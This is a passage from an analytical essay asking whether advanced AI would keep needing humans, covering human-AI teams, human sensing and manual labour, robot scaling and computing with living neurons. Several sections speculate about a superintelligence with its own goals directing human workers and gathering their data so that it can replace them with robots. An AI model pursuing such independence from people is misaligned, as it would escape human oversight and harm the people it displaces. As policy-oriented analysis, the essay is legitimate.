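Nielsen also cites a 2024 analysis of elite matches in which grandmasters who departed from an engine's advice won about 1 percent less often. He doesn't name the study, so readers can't check how many games it covered or which engines the players used. Yudkowsky and Soares also claim, in the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, that human-AI chess teams now play worse than AI alone, but they give no figures. The tournament evidence is enough to show that any human advantage has become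 very small, but it is weaker evidence that a careful human partner makes a top engine worse.

### Was it intuition?

Even when centaurs were winning, human intuition about chess may not have been the reason. *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared how the same players performed in ordinary chess, centaur chess and engine tournaments, where people choose and adjust the program but leave the moves to it.

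Once engines took part, success depended on skill at working with them rather than skill at ordinary chess. The two skills were unrelated or even negatively related. Krakowski and colleagues did not match centaurs (humans playing with engines) against engines alone, so their results don't show which was stronger. But they help explain how two amateurs, Cramton and Stephen, could beat a grandmaster. The pair listed their knowledge of the programs among their main strengths.

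Choosing, testing and comparing programs is useful work, but another program might be able to do it. Researchers tried a version of this by pairing Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, with Maia, a program that imitates human players. Maia is much weaker overall, but choosing the better program's move in each position could in principle have brought a large gain. A chess expert's knowledge of when to prefer each program captured only a small part of that gain. A network that learned to choose by trial and error, with no chess expertise, did better than the expert.

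This experiment supports the idea that human-like judgement can improve a stronger machine's play. But one program supplied that judgement, and another decided when to use it.

### More than a hundred experiments

Results from chess may not carry over to other work. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together.

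To compare results across different tasks, Vaccaro and colleagues divided each difference in performance by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. The result, with a small correction, is called Hedges' *g*. If the standard deviation on a test is 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means a score 2.3 points lower.

Teams did better than people alone, with an average *g* of 0.64. But they did worse than the person or the machine alone, whichever was better, with an average *g* of −0.23 (95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Part of this shortfall may be a statistical artefact, because the better of two noisy scores is often inflated by luck, and the team's score isn't selected in this way.

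The average also combines gains and losses. When people were better than the AI, the combined team beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI systems for different tasks. Before answering, participants saw the AI's prediction and sometimes a description of its accuracy on that type of case.

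| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If the person's and the machine's errors were independent, a team that always picked the right answer when either member had it would have scored about 88 percent on the reviews and 95 percent on the birds, roughly 15 points above its better member in each case. The bird team actually scored nine points above its better member, while the review team scored four points below. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for overruling a program that can.

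More than 95 percent of the systems gave people the final decision. This limits what the results can show about an advanced machine, which would presumably ask for people's opinions and then decide for itself. In the review experiment, a program that learned when people tended to be right might have benefited somewhat from their answers. But there was little to gain, because people were right only 55 percent of the time, and guessing would have been right about 50 percent of the time if half the reviews were fake.

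Explaining the AI's answers or displaying its confidence made no significant difference to the teams' results, but the kind of task did. The average effect was negative when people had to choose among fixed options (*g* = −0.27) and positive on creative tasks, such as producing text or images (*g* = 0.19). Nielsen describes this as clear evidence that people and AI do better together on creative work, but the creative average comes from only 34 results and its confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero.

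### The same result with newer AI

Most of these experiments used older AI that sorts or predicts things. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, looked at generative AI, which writes text and makes pictures. They gathered 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis.

Teams again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The confidence intervals overlap heavily with the earlier ones, so the apparently larger loss isn't good evidence that people have become more of a hindrance. Only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that had tested the AI by itself. Researchers have mostly studied how much AI helps people, and have far less data on whether people help AI.

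Teams did relatively better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments had assigned separate parts in advance, and their average gain (*g* = 0.22) could easily have been due to chance. The newer evidence is stronger, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that it doesn't show that dividing the work caused the better results, because experiments that did so may have differed in other ways.

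Another reason for caution is that AI agents did nearly all the work on the 2026 analysis. They searched for papers, screened 15,495 records, read the likely candidates and extracted the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each of three stages, which they describe as a sanity check. A second AI system from a different developer largely agreed with the first, but both could make the same mistakes. The analysis also covers only peer-reviewed experiments. Because peer review is slow, many of the AI systems tested will be older than the ones people now use.

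### Doctors with a chatbot

Medicine seems a good place to look for useful intuition, since experienced doctors often sense that something is wrong before they can explain why. Nielsen describes a 2024 trial at the University of Virginia in which doctors diagnosed difficult cases. By his account, doctors who could use ChatGPT and doctors with conventional resources both scored around 76 percent. ChatGPT alone scored over 92 percent, so the doctors would have gained about 16 points by copying its answers.

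A 2025 Stanford study of treatment decisions was somewhat more encouraging. Nielsen reports that the chatbot alone outperformed doctors who had only the internet, but doctors with the chatbot did as well as the chatbot alone.

In a study of radiologists that Nielsen cites, AI made some of them more accurate and others less accurate, a difference that an average can hide. Experience did not reliably predict which radiologists improved. Nielsen also says that people's adjustments tend to make algorithms' demand forecasts worse, unless the forecaster has information that the algorithm lacks.

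Nielsen got the chess amateurs' methods wrong, so his medical summaries also call for some care, though they agree with the broader pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found. Tests of diagnosis usually start from a written case, after someone has talked to the patient, examined them and decided what to write down. These tests therefore don't show whether a chatbot that interprets the notes better than doctors could also have produced them.

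### Where a person can still earn a place

People clearly still improve the answer when they are better than the machine at the task, as they were with the birds. They may also help when each side does the part of a job it does best. Both benefits depend on people doing something better than the machine, so neither would remain if the machine were better at every part and made its mistakes in the same places as people.

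Nielsen distinguishes judgement, meaning choices about how to do a task, from agency, meaning the decision to do it at all. He expects human judgement to lose value as AI improves, and agency to keep its value for longer. For example, he can have a program make a video without his help, but he still decides which video to make. Licklider gave people a similar role during his interim partnership. This role suits a machine that works for people. A superintelligence with goals of its own would already have reasons to choose one project over another, and it would need people's wishes only if those goals concerned people.

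Nielsen also expects exceptional people to remain useful after average ones have become a hindrance. For example, Steven Spielberg might still improve a film that an AI could have made alone, even when a competent amateur might spoil it. This is plausible and fits the finding that people who are better at a task make better partners, but it would still leave most people without a role.

Human help also takes time. Nielsen imagines an AI that is right 95 percent of the time and answers instantly, and a team that is right 96 percent of the time but needs 30 minutes of a person's labour for each case. He concludes that an organization would rightly choose the AI. The team would prevent one more error per 100 cases, which would take 50 hours of human work. That is far too much for sorting customer complaints, but it would be worthwhile if the error might make a bridge collapse.

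A machine could reduce this cost by consulting people only when it was unsure. Nielsen recommends a version of this for business forecasts, in which the AI makes the first estimate and flags items for an analyst to investigate. If the machine could tell which cases it was likely to get wrong, a person who checked one case in twenty might help nearly as much as one who checked them all. This is a good argument for keeping human advisers for now, but it also means that a machine would need fewer of them as it became more accurate.

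### How long do teams stay ahead?

The cases suggest a common sequence in which people are better at first, then teams of people and machines, then machines alone. Chess fits this fairly well. The best machine overtook the best person in 1997, teams (known as centaurs) were still winning major tournaments ten years later, and an unassisted engine won in 2017. Edwards dates the decisive change in correspondence chess to about 2021. Teams stayed ahead for between ten and 25 years, depending on the form of chess and how one interprets the mixed results of the intervening years.

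Other fields have moved much faster. Nielsen describes HealthBench, an evaluation that OpenAI published in 2025 and ran on its own models. Doctors could improve on the medical answers they were shown from GPT-4o, but not on those from GPT-4.1, a model only slightly newer. If this self-reported result is right, doctors stopped being able to improve the models' answers within months. With the fake reviews, people may never have been able to improve on the program's answers, because they were too poor at the task to know when the program was wrong.

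So chess is an unreliable guide to how long people will remain useful elsewhere. The arithmetic suggests that this depends on how quickly the machine improves, how much its errors differ from people's, and whether anyone can tell which of them to believe. Machines may well improve more slowly at work where nobody can check the answer for years, so people's judgement could stay useful for longer there. But slow feedback also makes it harder for people to learn good judgement and for a machine to identify whose judgement is good.

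Even if human intuition kept improving a machine's answers, this would protect few people. A machine that tracked which radiologists improved its answers could consult only those. It could also use their past decisions to train a program to imitate them, as Maia imitates chess players.

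## Do machines need people to sense and handle the physical world?

A chatbot can explain how to fix a leaking pipe, but it can't reach under the sink or, without a sensor there, detect whether the pipe is still leaking. Software depends on people to check most facts of this kind and to do most repairs. Today's machines clearly lack bodies as versatile as ours and would benefit from having them. But the argument also assumes that people will remain the cheapest source of sensing and physical work, which is doubtful because engineers are working on both sensors and robots.

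### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers play checkers or take intelligence tests as well as an adult, but hard or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive things and move around. This pattern, in which tasks that are easy for people can be hard for machines and vice versa, is called Moravec's paradox. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, gives the example that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but could not pick out each cat in a photograph as well as people do until the 2010s.

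Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has been improving animals' senses and movements for a very long time, whereas abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Erdil adds that for natural selection to refine a skill, the skill must also have mattered a great deal for survival or reproduction. Basic communication is old too, but an animal gains little from communicating well if the rest of its species cannot.

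Our genes can't encode these skills directly, because the brain has about 100 trillion connections and the genome has only about three billion letters. Erdil concludes that evolution must have improved how brains learn. He also estimates that a brain has about as much raw processing power as one H100 AI chip. If he is right, people see and move so well because brains use better learning methods, and engineers may be able to find those methods or work around them.

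Erdil suggests a rough test for which jobs machines will take first. If the best people at a task are far better than typical people with the same training, evolution has probably not done much to perfect the skill, and machines should master it early. He therefore expects programmers and novelists to be automated before car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. He calls the whole account speculative.

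The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that the paradox is real. In an essay for AI as Normal Technology, he points out that nobody has tested it. A fair test would include tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright a picture is, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs. Researchers find the easy tasks boring and the hard ones hopeless, so they mostly discuss tasks at which either people or machines are much better, and that selection alone could create the pattern.

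Narayanan also argues that the paradox gives false comfort about robots. Computer vision was a standard example of something machines could not do until object recognition improved dramatically in about 2012 and 2013. The main ideas behind this improvement had existed since the 1980s, before Moravec published his book. Robotics could have a similar breakthrough. The paradox may describe fairly well which skills have lagged so far, but it gives no reason to think they will always lag.

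### Borrowing people's eyes

Just before that breakthrough, the American military research agency DARPA tested a surveillance system that used a person's brain as one of its parts. A 120-megapixel camera watched a wide area, and software picked out possible threats. A person wearing a cap of electrodes then viewed the selected images at about ten a second, according to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *High Resolution, Human Cognition* (2012). The brain produces a signal called the P-300 when it notices something significant, even if the person isn't consciously aware of it, and the computer used this signal to identify the images that mattered.

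DARPA's own account, *Linking human brainwaves, improved sensors and cognitive algorithms to improve target detection* (2012), reports that without a person, the camera and software raised 810 false alarms an hour, which a passing bird or a swaying branch could set off. With a person wearing the cap, the system raised five false alarms an hour, out of 2,304 events, and recognised 91 percent of targets. Military Embedded Systems' *DARPA surveillance system uses EEG for image filtering* (2012) reports that more traditional cameras recognised 53 percent of targets.

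The human contribution was large but would not have required many people. If each event took one image, a viewer could look at all 2,304 in under four minutes, so one person could in principle have served about 15 cameras. Diplomatic Courier reports that adding a commercial radar raised the detection rate to 100 percent, so another machine detected the targets that had been missed. It also describes the 91 percent as a share of the threats that the viewer's mind registered, which would exclude any the viewer overlooked.

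Other projects relied on human vision on a much larger scale. The website test reCAPTCHA had visitors type words from scanned pages that software had failed to read. Galaxy Zoo asked volunteers to sort galaxies by shape. Developers also used people's answers from projects like these to train neural networks, which can now do much of the routine reading and sorting.

Spammers' programs needed to get past website tests, so a trade grew up in which people solved the tests for money. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) cites research that found prices as low as a dollar per thousand tests. The programs needed human eyes, but the work paid little because almost anyone could do it.

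### Errands for AI agents

In early February 2026 the software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his cofounder Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people. An agent is an AI system that uses tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks. The homepage read "AI can't touch grass. You can," according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'*. An agent can search for people by skill, location and price, post a task and pay when someone completes it. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) describes tasks such as checking whether a shop's address exists and holding up a street sign for a photograph.

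The number of people who signed up is impressive, but there is much less evidence of completed work. Mehta and Deshkumar collected the public listings on 20 February:

| Measure | Number |
|---|---|
| Registered workers, according to the platform | 539,000 |
| Public listings | 303 |
| Places for workers in those listings | 12,049 |
| Places filled | 295 |
| Listings marked as completed | 37 |
| Completed listings with at least one place filled | 2 |

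About 2.4 percent of the places had been filled. (One sentence in the paper treats 295 as a number of listings, but the paper's breakdown of listings by status rules that out.) People had sent in 50,953 applications. One researcher applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, did it and sent proof, but nobody accepted the application or paid. An Ars Technica reporter apparently had a similar experience and earned nothing (*I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman*, 2026).

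By July the platform claimed more than 776,000 sign-ups, according to JURIST. The number of listings had also grown, but by much less. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, searched RentAHuman and two similar sites on 31 May and found 981 listings, all but one on RentAHuman. The requesters or the platform had already cancelled 531 of them. In August the two rival sites had four open listings in total.

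It is also unclear how many of the customers were machines. After YeckehZaare removed advertisements and other listings that requested nothing, only 72 of the remaining 779 were labelled as coming from an agent or bot. These labels are unreliable. In February, 99 of the 303 listings had arrived through channels meant for software, and all 99 were labelled "human". But people can use those channels too, so the true share of machine customers could be higher or lower than either count suggests.

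Many of the jobs did not require the worker to be in a particular place. In February about 92 percent of listings allowed remote work, and in May about half of the 779 listings required some physical action. Both studies cover only public advertisements, and agents can also book workers directly, so the listings may understate activity. Still, the studies suggest that RentAHuman is short of jobs rather than workers. AI agents may need people to do physical tasks, but so far they have not hired many this way.

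### Remote operators and filmed workers

People also supply judgement and coordination to machines that have their own cameras and motors. Driverless taxi companies employ staff who advise a car remotely when it gets stuck, and some robot makers use remote operators for tasks their robots have not learned.

The number of operators needed can fall quickly as the machines improve. Suppose a car needs help for one minute in every hour of driving. One operator could then look after at most 60 cars, or fewer so that cars don't have to wait for help. If the car improves and needs only one minute of help every ten hours, the limit rises to 600. A fleet that grew fivefold would then need half as many operators as before, even though each car would still occasionally depend on a person.

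Developers also pay people to film themselves doing ordinary chores, or to guide a robot's arms through a task, so that a neural network can learn from the recordings. This demand for human skill may last for some years, because data about physical work is much scarcer than text. But these people are in the same position as Butler's machine-makers, because the better they do the job, the sooner robots can do it without them.

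### Sight, hearing, touch and smell

The sensory entries on the Fitts list, the 1951 comparison of people and machines, covered detecting faint light and sound and recognising patterns in them. Machines have since overtaken people at detecting faint light. Laboratory instruments routinely register single photons, and cameras can use infrared and ultraviolet light. The neuroscientist Anil Seth writes in *Being You. A New Science of Consciousness* that our eyes respond to only "a tiny slice" of the electromagnetic spectrum.

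Recognition was the harder part, and in 1951 no instrument could match a driver at recognising her own car. Driverless cars now have to recognise other cars, cyclists and traffic lights. Narayanan, who is generally sceptical of grand claims about AI, considers driverless cars already much safer than human drivers. They also use other sensors, such as radar, and companies choose where to run them, so their safety does not prove that machine vision is better than human vision in every setting. But it is no longer plausible that machines need people to see for them in everyday situations.

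Microphones can likewise pick up sounds too high or too low for people to hear. People are good at following a voice in a noisy room, but they can follow only one at a time. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, call this a "deplorable bug", since it would be more useful to follow every conversation at once. A computer with enough microphones could in principle transcribe each conversation separately.

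Touch seems to be the strongest case for needing people, though it isn't among the abilities on the Fitts list. A person can find a key at the bottom of a bag without looking, and notice a glass slipping in time to grip it harder. Engineers can measure a force at one point very precisely, but they find it harder to cover a whole hand with sensors that survive daily use and to turn the readings into the right movement within a fraction of a second. Erdil expects this kind of skill to protect mechanics and plumbers.

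Smell is a weaker reason for machines to need people. A cheap alarm detects carbon monoxide, which people cannot smell. Machines have more trouble recognising complicated mixtures, such as the smell of food that has just started to go off, but when people need a very sensitive nose they usually use a dog.

Apart from touch, then, people would be useful to a machine mainly because they can go to a place and act on what they sense there. Often a phone's camera would do the sensing, and the person would only carry it to the right place and point it. In YeckehZaare's sample of listings, 37 percent called for a photograph and 27 percent for a video.

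### Ten bits a second

When a machine relies on what a person sees, the person has to report it, and people report slowly. Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits a second. They count the different things a person could have done in a given time, ignoring variations that don't matter to the task, such as how hard a typist hits a key. A fast typist copies English at 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second.

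Other tasks give similar results. A champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded first looked at the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in about 12 bits a second. The estimates in the paper's table range from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, so the figure of 10 bits a second is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

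The senses take in far more than 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister estimate the capacity of the six million cone cells in one eye at about 1.6 billion bits a second. If all eight billion people reported what they saw at 10 bits a second, the total would be 80 billion bits a second, about the capacity of the cones in 50 eyes. DARPA's electrode cap did not exceed this limit on human output either. Ten yes-or-no judgements a second carry at most 10 bits, or about 0.8 if only one image in a hundred shows a target.

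Elon Musk has said his brain-implant company, Neuralink, is meant to solve this problem with a fast connection that would let people be "symbiotic with AI". Zheng and Meister predict that his brain would still communicate at only about 10 bits a second, which a telephone could already handle. Current devices can be much slower than that. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people managed about 5 to 6 bits a second with a mouse and less than half a bit a second with the brain-computer interface. The study tested one such interface, and better ones might come closer to 10 bits a second.

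According to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the estimate of 10 bits a second "airtight" for conscious tasks but thought that unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. Paradromics, which makes brain implants, calculates that even a crude description of posture takes about 465 bits a second, assuming 14 groups of joints with 10 positions each, measured 10 times a second (14 × log₂ 10 × 10). That overstates how much the brain controls, because a person's posture at one moment largely predicts their posture a tenth of a second later. But the true figure could still be well above 10.

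Counting bits also doesn't measure how useful the information is. A person would need 28 days without sleep to transmit a three-megabyte photograph at 10 bits a second, but could say "the valve is stuck open" in two seconds, and that might be all the information the machine needed. People pick out what matters before reporting it, which is useful as long as they do this better than the machine would.

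A slow connection is less of a problem when the machine is giving the instructions. "Tighten the left-hand bolt" carries very few bits, but it is enough for an experienced mechanic, who already knows how to find the bolt, hold the spanner and stop before the thread breaks. People are therefore better suited to handling objects for a machine than to sensing for it.

### AI gives the orders

In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note from Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect AI to rely on people for a time to sense and handle the physical world. They think AI will automate thinking before physical work, partly because data about physical tasks is expensive to gather. In the meantime, AI would direct human workers. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that the AI could watch what they did and advise them from moment to moment. It could also reorganise whole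 factories and coordinate thousands of people on one project.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. AI advice might make the average manual worker twice as productive, and better management might make firms three times as productive. The number of manual workers might also double, as people whose thinking was no longer useful moved into physical jobs. Multiplying these gives 12, which they round to 10. All three figures are guesses based on differences between today's workers and firms. The guess about worker productivity is perhaps the least reliable, because the best workers may be stronger or more practised than the rest as well as better informed.

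People would be indispensable during this period, because an AI that could outthink everyone but had few robots would depend on them for almost all physical work, including repairing its own computers. But people can only become so productive at manual work, and growth beyond that point would need robots. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to take over gradually until networks of automated factories can produce all their own machinery, including more robots. They think the earliest autonomous robots might specialise in making other robots, since that would be their most valuable use.

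According to IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025), the Japanese company FANUC has had a factory near Mount Fuji since 2001 in which robots assemble other robots around the clock, without lights or human supervision. These robots still fall well short of reproducing themselves, because people have to mine the metal, make the chips and build the next factory.

### What a robot costs

Robots have been cheaper than people at some narrow jobs for years. Chatham House (2018) put the cost of a human welder in an American car factory at about $25 an hour and that of a robot doing the same work at about $8. But a welding robot repeats a fixed movement on parts that arrive in a fixed position, and it can't investigate why parts have stopped arriving.

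General-purpose robots, often roughly human-shaped, are meant to fill that gap, and they are no longer very expensive. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* gives a price of around $13,500 for a child-sized model from the Chinese company Unitree. It calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks by replacing a $30-an-hour worker around the clock. The arithmetic is right, since 168 hours at $30 is $5,040 a week, but it leaves out electricity and repairs and assumes that the robot works as well as a person and never stops.

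Even a robot that did a tenth as much useful work would pay for itself in 60 weeks, excluding running costs. So whether people keep these jobs probably depends on whether a robot can do the work without somebody standing by to step in when it fails, not on the price of the hardware.

### How long could people stay useful as hands?

Once AI can control robots as well as people control their own bodies, the next limit is how fast factories can build robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots could at first double in about a year, although an appendix to the same note gives a figure of a few years. One of their methods compares the annual output of American factories with the value of the factories' buildings and equipment. The output is worth about half as much, so factories that built only more factories could double in roughly two years. They then shorten this estimate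 because AI would run the factories better.

Their other method starts with a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 worth of work a year, which repays its cost in five months. They lengthen this because making more robots would also require new factories, and building quickly costs more. Both methods give a doubling time of about a year, but neither is precise, and they call the note rough. The most recent doubling in the number of robots took six years.

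They also expect each doubling to take less time than the last, because manufacturers improve as they produce more. They estimate that the doubling time would halve after one to five doublings, compared with about three in the economy as a whole.

Factories had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots when the note was written. The table shows how long it would take to get from 100,000 robots to a billion, a round number for a worldwide manual workforce. That increase takes a little over 13 doublings.

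| First doubling takes | Later doublings take just as long | Doubling time halves after every 5 doublings | Doubling time halves after every 3 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 13 years | 8 years | 6 years |
| 2 years | 27 years | 17 years | 11 years |
| 6 years | 80 years | 50 years | 34 years |

Davidson and Hadshar's estimates correspond roughly to the two right-hand columns of the top two rows, which range from 6 to 17 years. These times would be shorter if each robot did the work of several people, as they also assume. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for robot numbers eventually doubling every week.

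There are good reasons to expect a slower pace than the table shows. The table starts once capable robots exist, so it leaves out the time needed to develop them. Narayanan points out that factories took 40 years to replace steam power with electricity, and that the driverless cars now coming into use have been tested on public roads for more than 15 years. A shortage of one mineral or one type of component could also delay the whole process. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that raw materials will be a serious limit, because manufacturers have generally found substitutes, but they acknowledge that some kinds of equipment may not get cheaper as fast as robots do.

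However, people made all the decisions in the slow historical examples. An AI that depended on human labor would have a strong reason to build robots, and it could plan the new factories itself and have people build them.

Directing human workers might also shorten the time that AI needs them, because their work would produce data for training robots. Robot developers mainly lack data about how people do physical work, and an AI that directed millions of workers through body-worn cameras would collect it all day. Whenever a plumber followed the AI's advice, the camera would record what he did with his hands and whether the leak stopped.

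## Could living tissue, animals or ecosystems be useful to machines?

Human cells and other living things can also be useful to machines. An Australian company sells computers that contain human neurons, and an Israeli one is developing a cancer test in which software interprets the behaviour of sniffing dogs. The scientist James Lovelock argued that machines would need the whole living world to keep the Earth cool.

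Machines could benefit from living things in all these ways, whether cells in a dish, dogs or forests, without benefiting from people. So even where living things are useful, it remains doubtful that machines would have to keep humans alive and well to get the benefit.

### Computing with a reservoir

One way to compute with living tissue is to learn to interpret its responses without training the tissue itself. In this approach, called reservoir computing, the tissue serves as the reservoir, a fixed non-linear system that transforms the input in a complicated way. A simple readout then multiplies each of the reservoir's responses by a weight and adds up the results. Training changes only those weights.

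The small network that computes exclusive-or shows how this works. If an engineer fixes its two ReLU units in advance, they form a tiny reservoir, and training only has to find the two weights that combine their responses. A realistic reservoir may have hundreds of units with random connections, in the hope that some weighted sum of their responses will be useful. The connections also form loops, so the reservoir's state depends on recent inputs as well as the current one:

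state now = *f*(A × previous state + B × current input)

output = R × state now

Here *f* is a non-linear function, and A, B and R are tables of weights. A and B stay fixed, and training determines only R, usually by ordinary linear regression, which takes very little computing power.

Since nobody has to adjust the reservoir, any physical system might work in place of a program if it responds non-linearly and keeps some trace of recent input, as a pond does for a while after somebody throws in a stone.

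Guo, a researcher at Indiana University, and his colleagues used a brain organoid, a small clump of tissue grown from stem cells, as the reservoir in a system called Brainoware. Ordinary hardware delivered the input and read the output. According to Scimex's *Cyborg brain in a dish can do maths*, one task was to identify which of eight men was speaking in each of 240 recordings of Japanese vowels. Brainoware was about 78 percent accurate, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing.

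Brainoware also had to predict the Hénon map, a sequence of numbers that looks erratic but follows a short rule. In the usual version, the next number is 1 − 1.4 × (current number)² + 0.3 × (previous number). The organoid predicted it slightly less accurately than a standard kind of neural network given the same data.

A non-living reservoir can do this second task with two components, one that squares the current number and one that stores the previous number. A readout that weights them by −1.4 and 0.3, then adds 1, gives the next number exactly. This comparison is unfair because somebody who knows the rule has to choose the components, but the neural network that beat the organoid was a general-purpose design.

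Other physical systems can compute too. Information Age's *This Melbourne data centre runs on human brain cells* also describes a light-based chip from the University of Sydney that classified more than 10,000 medical images with 90 to 99 percent accuracy. Training shapes the chip's internal structure, so it isn't a reservoir, and its tasks are too different from Brainoware's for a direct comparison. An organoid isn't strictly a fixed reservoir either, because its neurons change their connections. Those changes may help it learn, but they could also make a previously trained readout less accurate.

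### Neurons that play Pong

Researchers at the Australian company Cortical Labs wanted the neurons themselves to learn. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes DishBrain, a system in which a layer of neurons on a chip played a simple version of the video game Pong. Some layers used neurons from the brains of mouse embryos, and others used neurons grown from human stem cells. Eight electrodes stimulated the neurons in a pattern that depended on the ball's position. Activity in some parts of the layer moved the paddle up, and activity in other parts moved it down.

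Neurons in a dish get no reward from winning a game, so the team needed a substitute. They relied on a theory that neural systems act in ways that make their input more predictable. The neurons received a brief, regular burst of stimulation when the paddle hit the ball and four seconds of random stimulation when it missed. If the theory is right, the neurons should settle into activity that avoids misses.

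Both the mouse and the human cultures hit the ball more often in the last 15 minutes of a session than in the first five. Performance did not improve when the chip held no cells, when the neurons received no information about the ball, or when random noise moved the paddle. The human cultures started worse than the mouse cultures and finished slightly better. Cultures that received the ball's position but no signal after a miss did not improve, which indicated that feedback was essential. Kagan and colleagues call the cultures sentient, but in the narrow sense that they respond to sensory input through adaptive internal processes.

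The cultures still played poorly. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025) reports that an average culture played about 69 rallies in 20 minutes. That is about one miss every 17 seconds, including an interruption of about eight seconds after each miss.

Khajehnejad and colleagues also gave three standard learning algorithms 70 rallies each, and the cultures did better than all of them. After tens of thousands of rallies, all three had overtaken the cultures. Learning from few examples is useful when practice is limited, for instance because a robot might break what it is handling. It matters little in Pong, because a computer can simulate rallies quickly, and a program that simply moves the paddle towards the ball needs no practice. The team also saw improved learning in software based on the same theory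 as DishBrain, so engineers may be able to copy some of the neurons' advantage.

### From Doom to data centres

Cortical Labs now sells the CL1, a box that combines neurons, a chip and a life-support system. In early 2026 the company showed 200,000 human neurons playing the shooting game Doom. The neurons played clumsily and their character died often, according to Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*, but neurons paired with a learning algorithm did better than the algorithm alone.

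It is hard to tell how much the neurons contributed. Software turned the game into electrical stimulation, and a software decoder turned the neurons' activity into moves. The developer, Sean Cole, had warned that the decoder tended to start playing the game by itself. Buntz (2026), in *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud*, tested this without any neurons. In his main set of runs, 27 percent of games passed a modest score when the decoder received its normal kind of signal. Only 7 percent did when he replaced the signal with noise, and 8 percent when he silenced it. The results varied a lot between random starting points.

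So the decoder was using its input. But Buntz's test involved no living cells, so the useful signal must have come from software, which gives little reason to think that only neurons can supply one. The project's documentation, *doom neuron*, claims that the system learned with real neurons and did not learn at all with random or missing signals. A better test would compare the neurons with a non-living reservoir of similar size.

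The main commercial argument for neurons is that they use less energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and Guo told Scientific American that silicon with similar computing power would need at least a million times as much. The Swiss company FinalSpark claims a similar advantage for its processors, according to The Next Web's *A data centre rack running on living neurons*.

A dish of neurons isn't automatically as efficient as a brain, however. A CL1 uses about 25 watts and can hold about 800,000 neurons, or roughly 31 millionths of a watt per neuron. A brain has about 86 billion neurons and uses roughly a quarter of a billionth of a watt per neuron. The CL1 therefore uses more than 100,000 times as much power per neuron, partly because it has to run pumps, mix gases and control the temperature. Larger cultures could spread the power used for these tasks over more cells.

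For small tasks, silicon can use far less power than a CL1. According to *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids*, brain-inspired chips such as Intel's Loihi run on milliwatts, but their projected power rises to kilowatts or megawatts as engineers approach the complexity of the brain's cortex. The case for neurons is therefore strongest at a scale that nobody has built yet.

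In August 2026 Cortical Labs and its partners showed a rack of 20 CL1s in Singapore. The Next Web pointed out that the announcement gave no figure for how much work the rack does per watt. Cortical Labs has another 120 units in Melbourne and says it has kept cells alive for 500 days, although it has to replace the tubing every five or six months. Its founder, Hon Weng Chong, told Information Age that the technology is "not meant to replace traditional silicon".

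Even if neurons prove worth using, machines might need very few people to supply them. Cortical Labs' chief scientist, Brett Kagan, told Scientific American that a small amount of blood or skin is enough to start "an indefinite supply of neural cells". A machine that needed human neurons might therefore need only a single donation, and could freeze the stem cells made from it. Mouse neurons played Pong nearly as well as human ones, so the machine might not need a human donor at all.

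### Dogs that smell cancer

Tumours change the mixture of chemicals in a person's breath, and dogs can learn to recognise the difference. Dogs can detect some smells at several parts per trillion, according to *The Use of Breath Analysis in the Management of Lung Cancer*.

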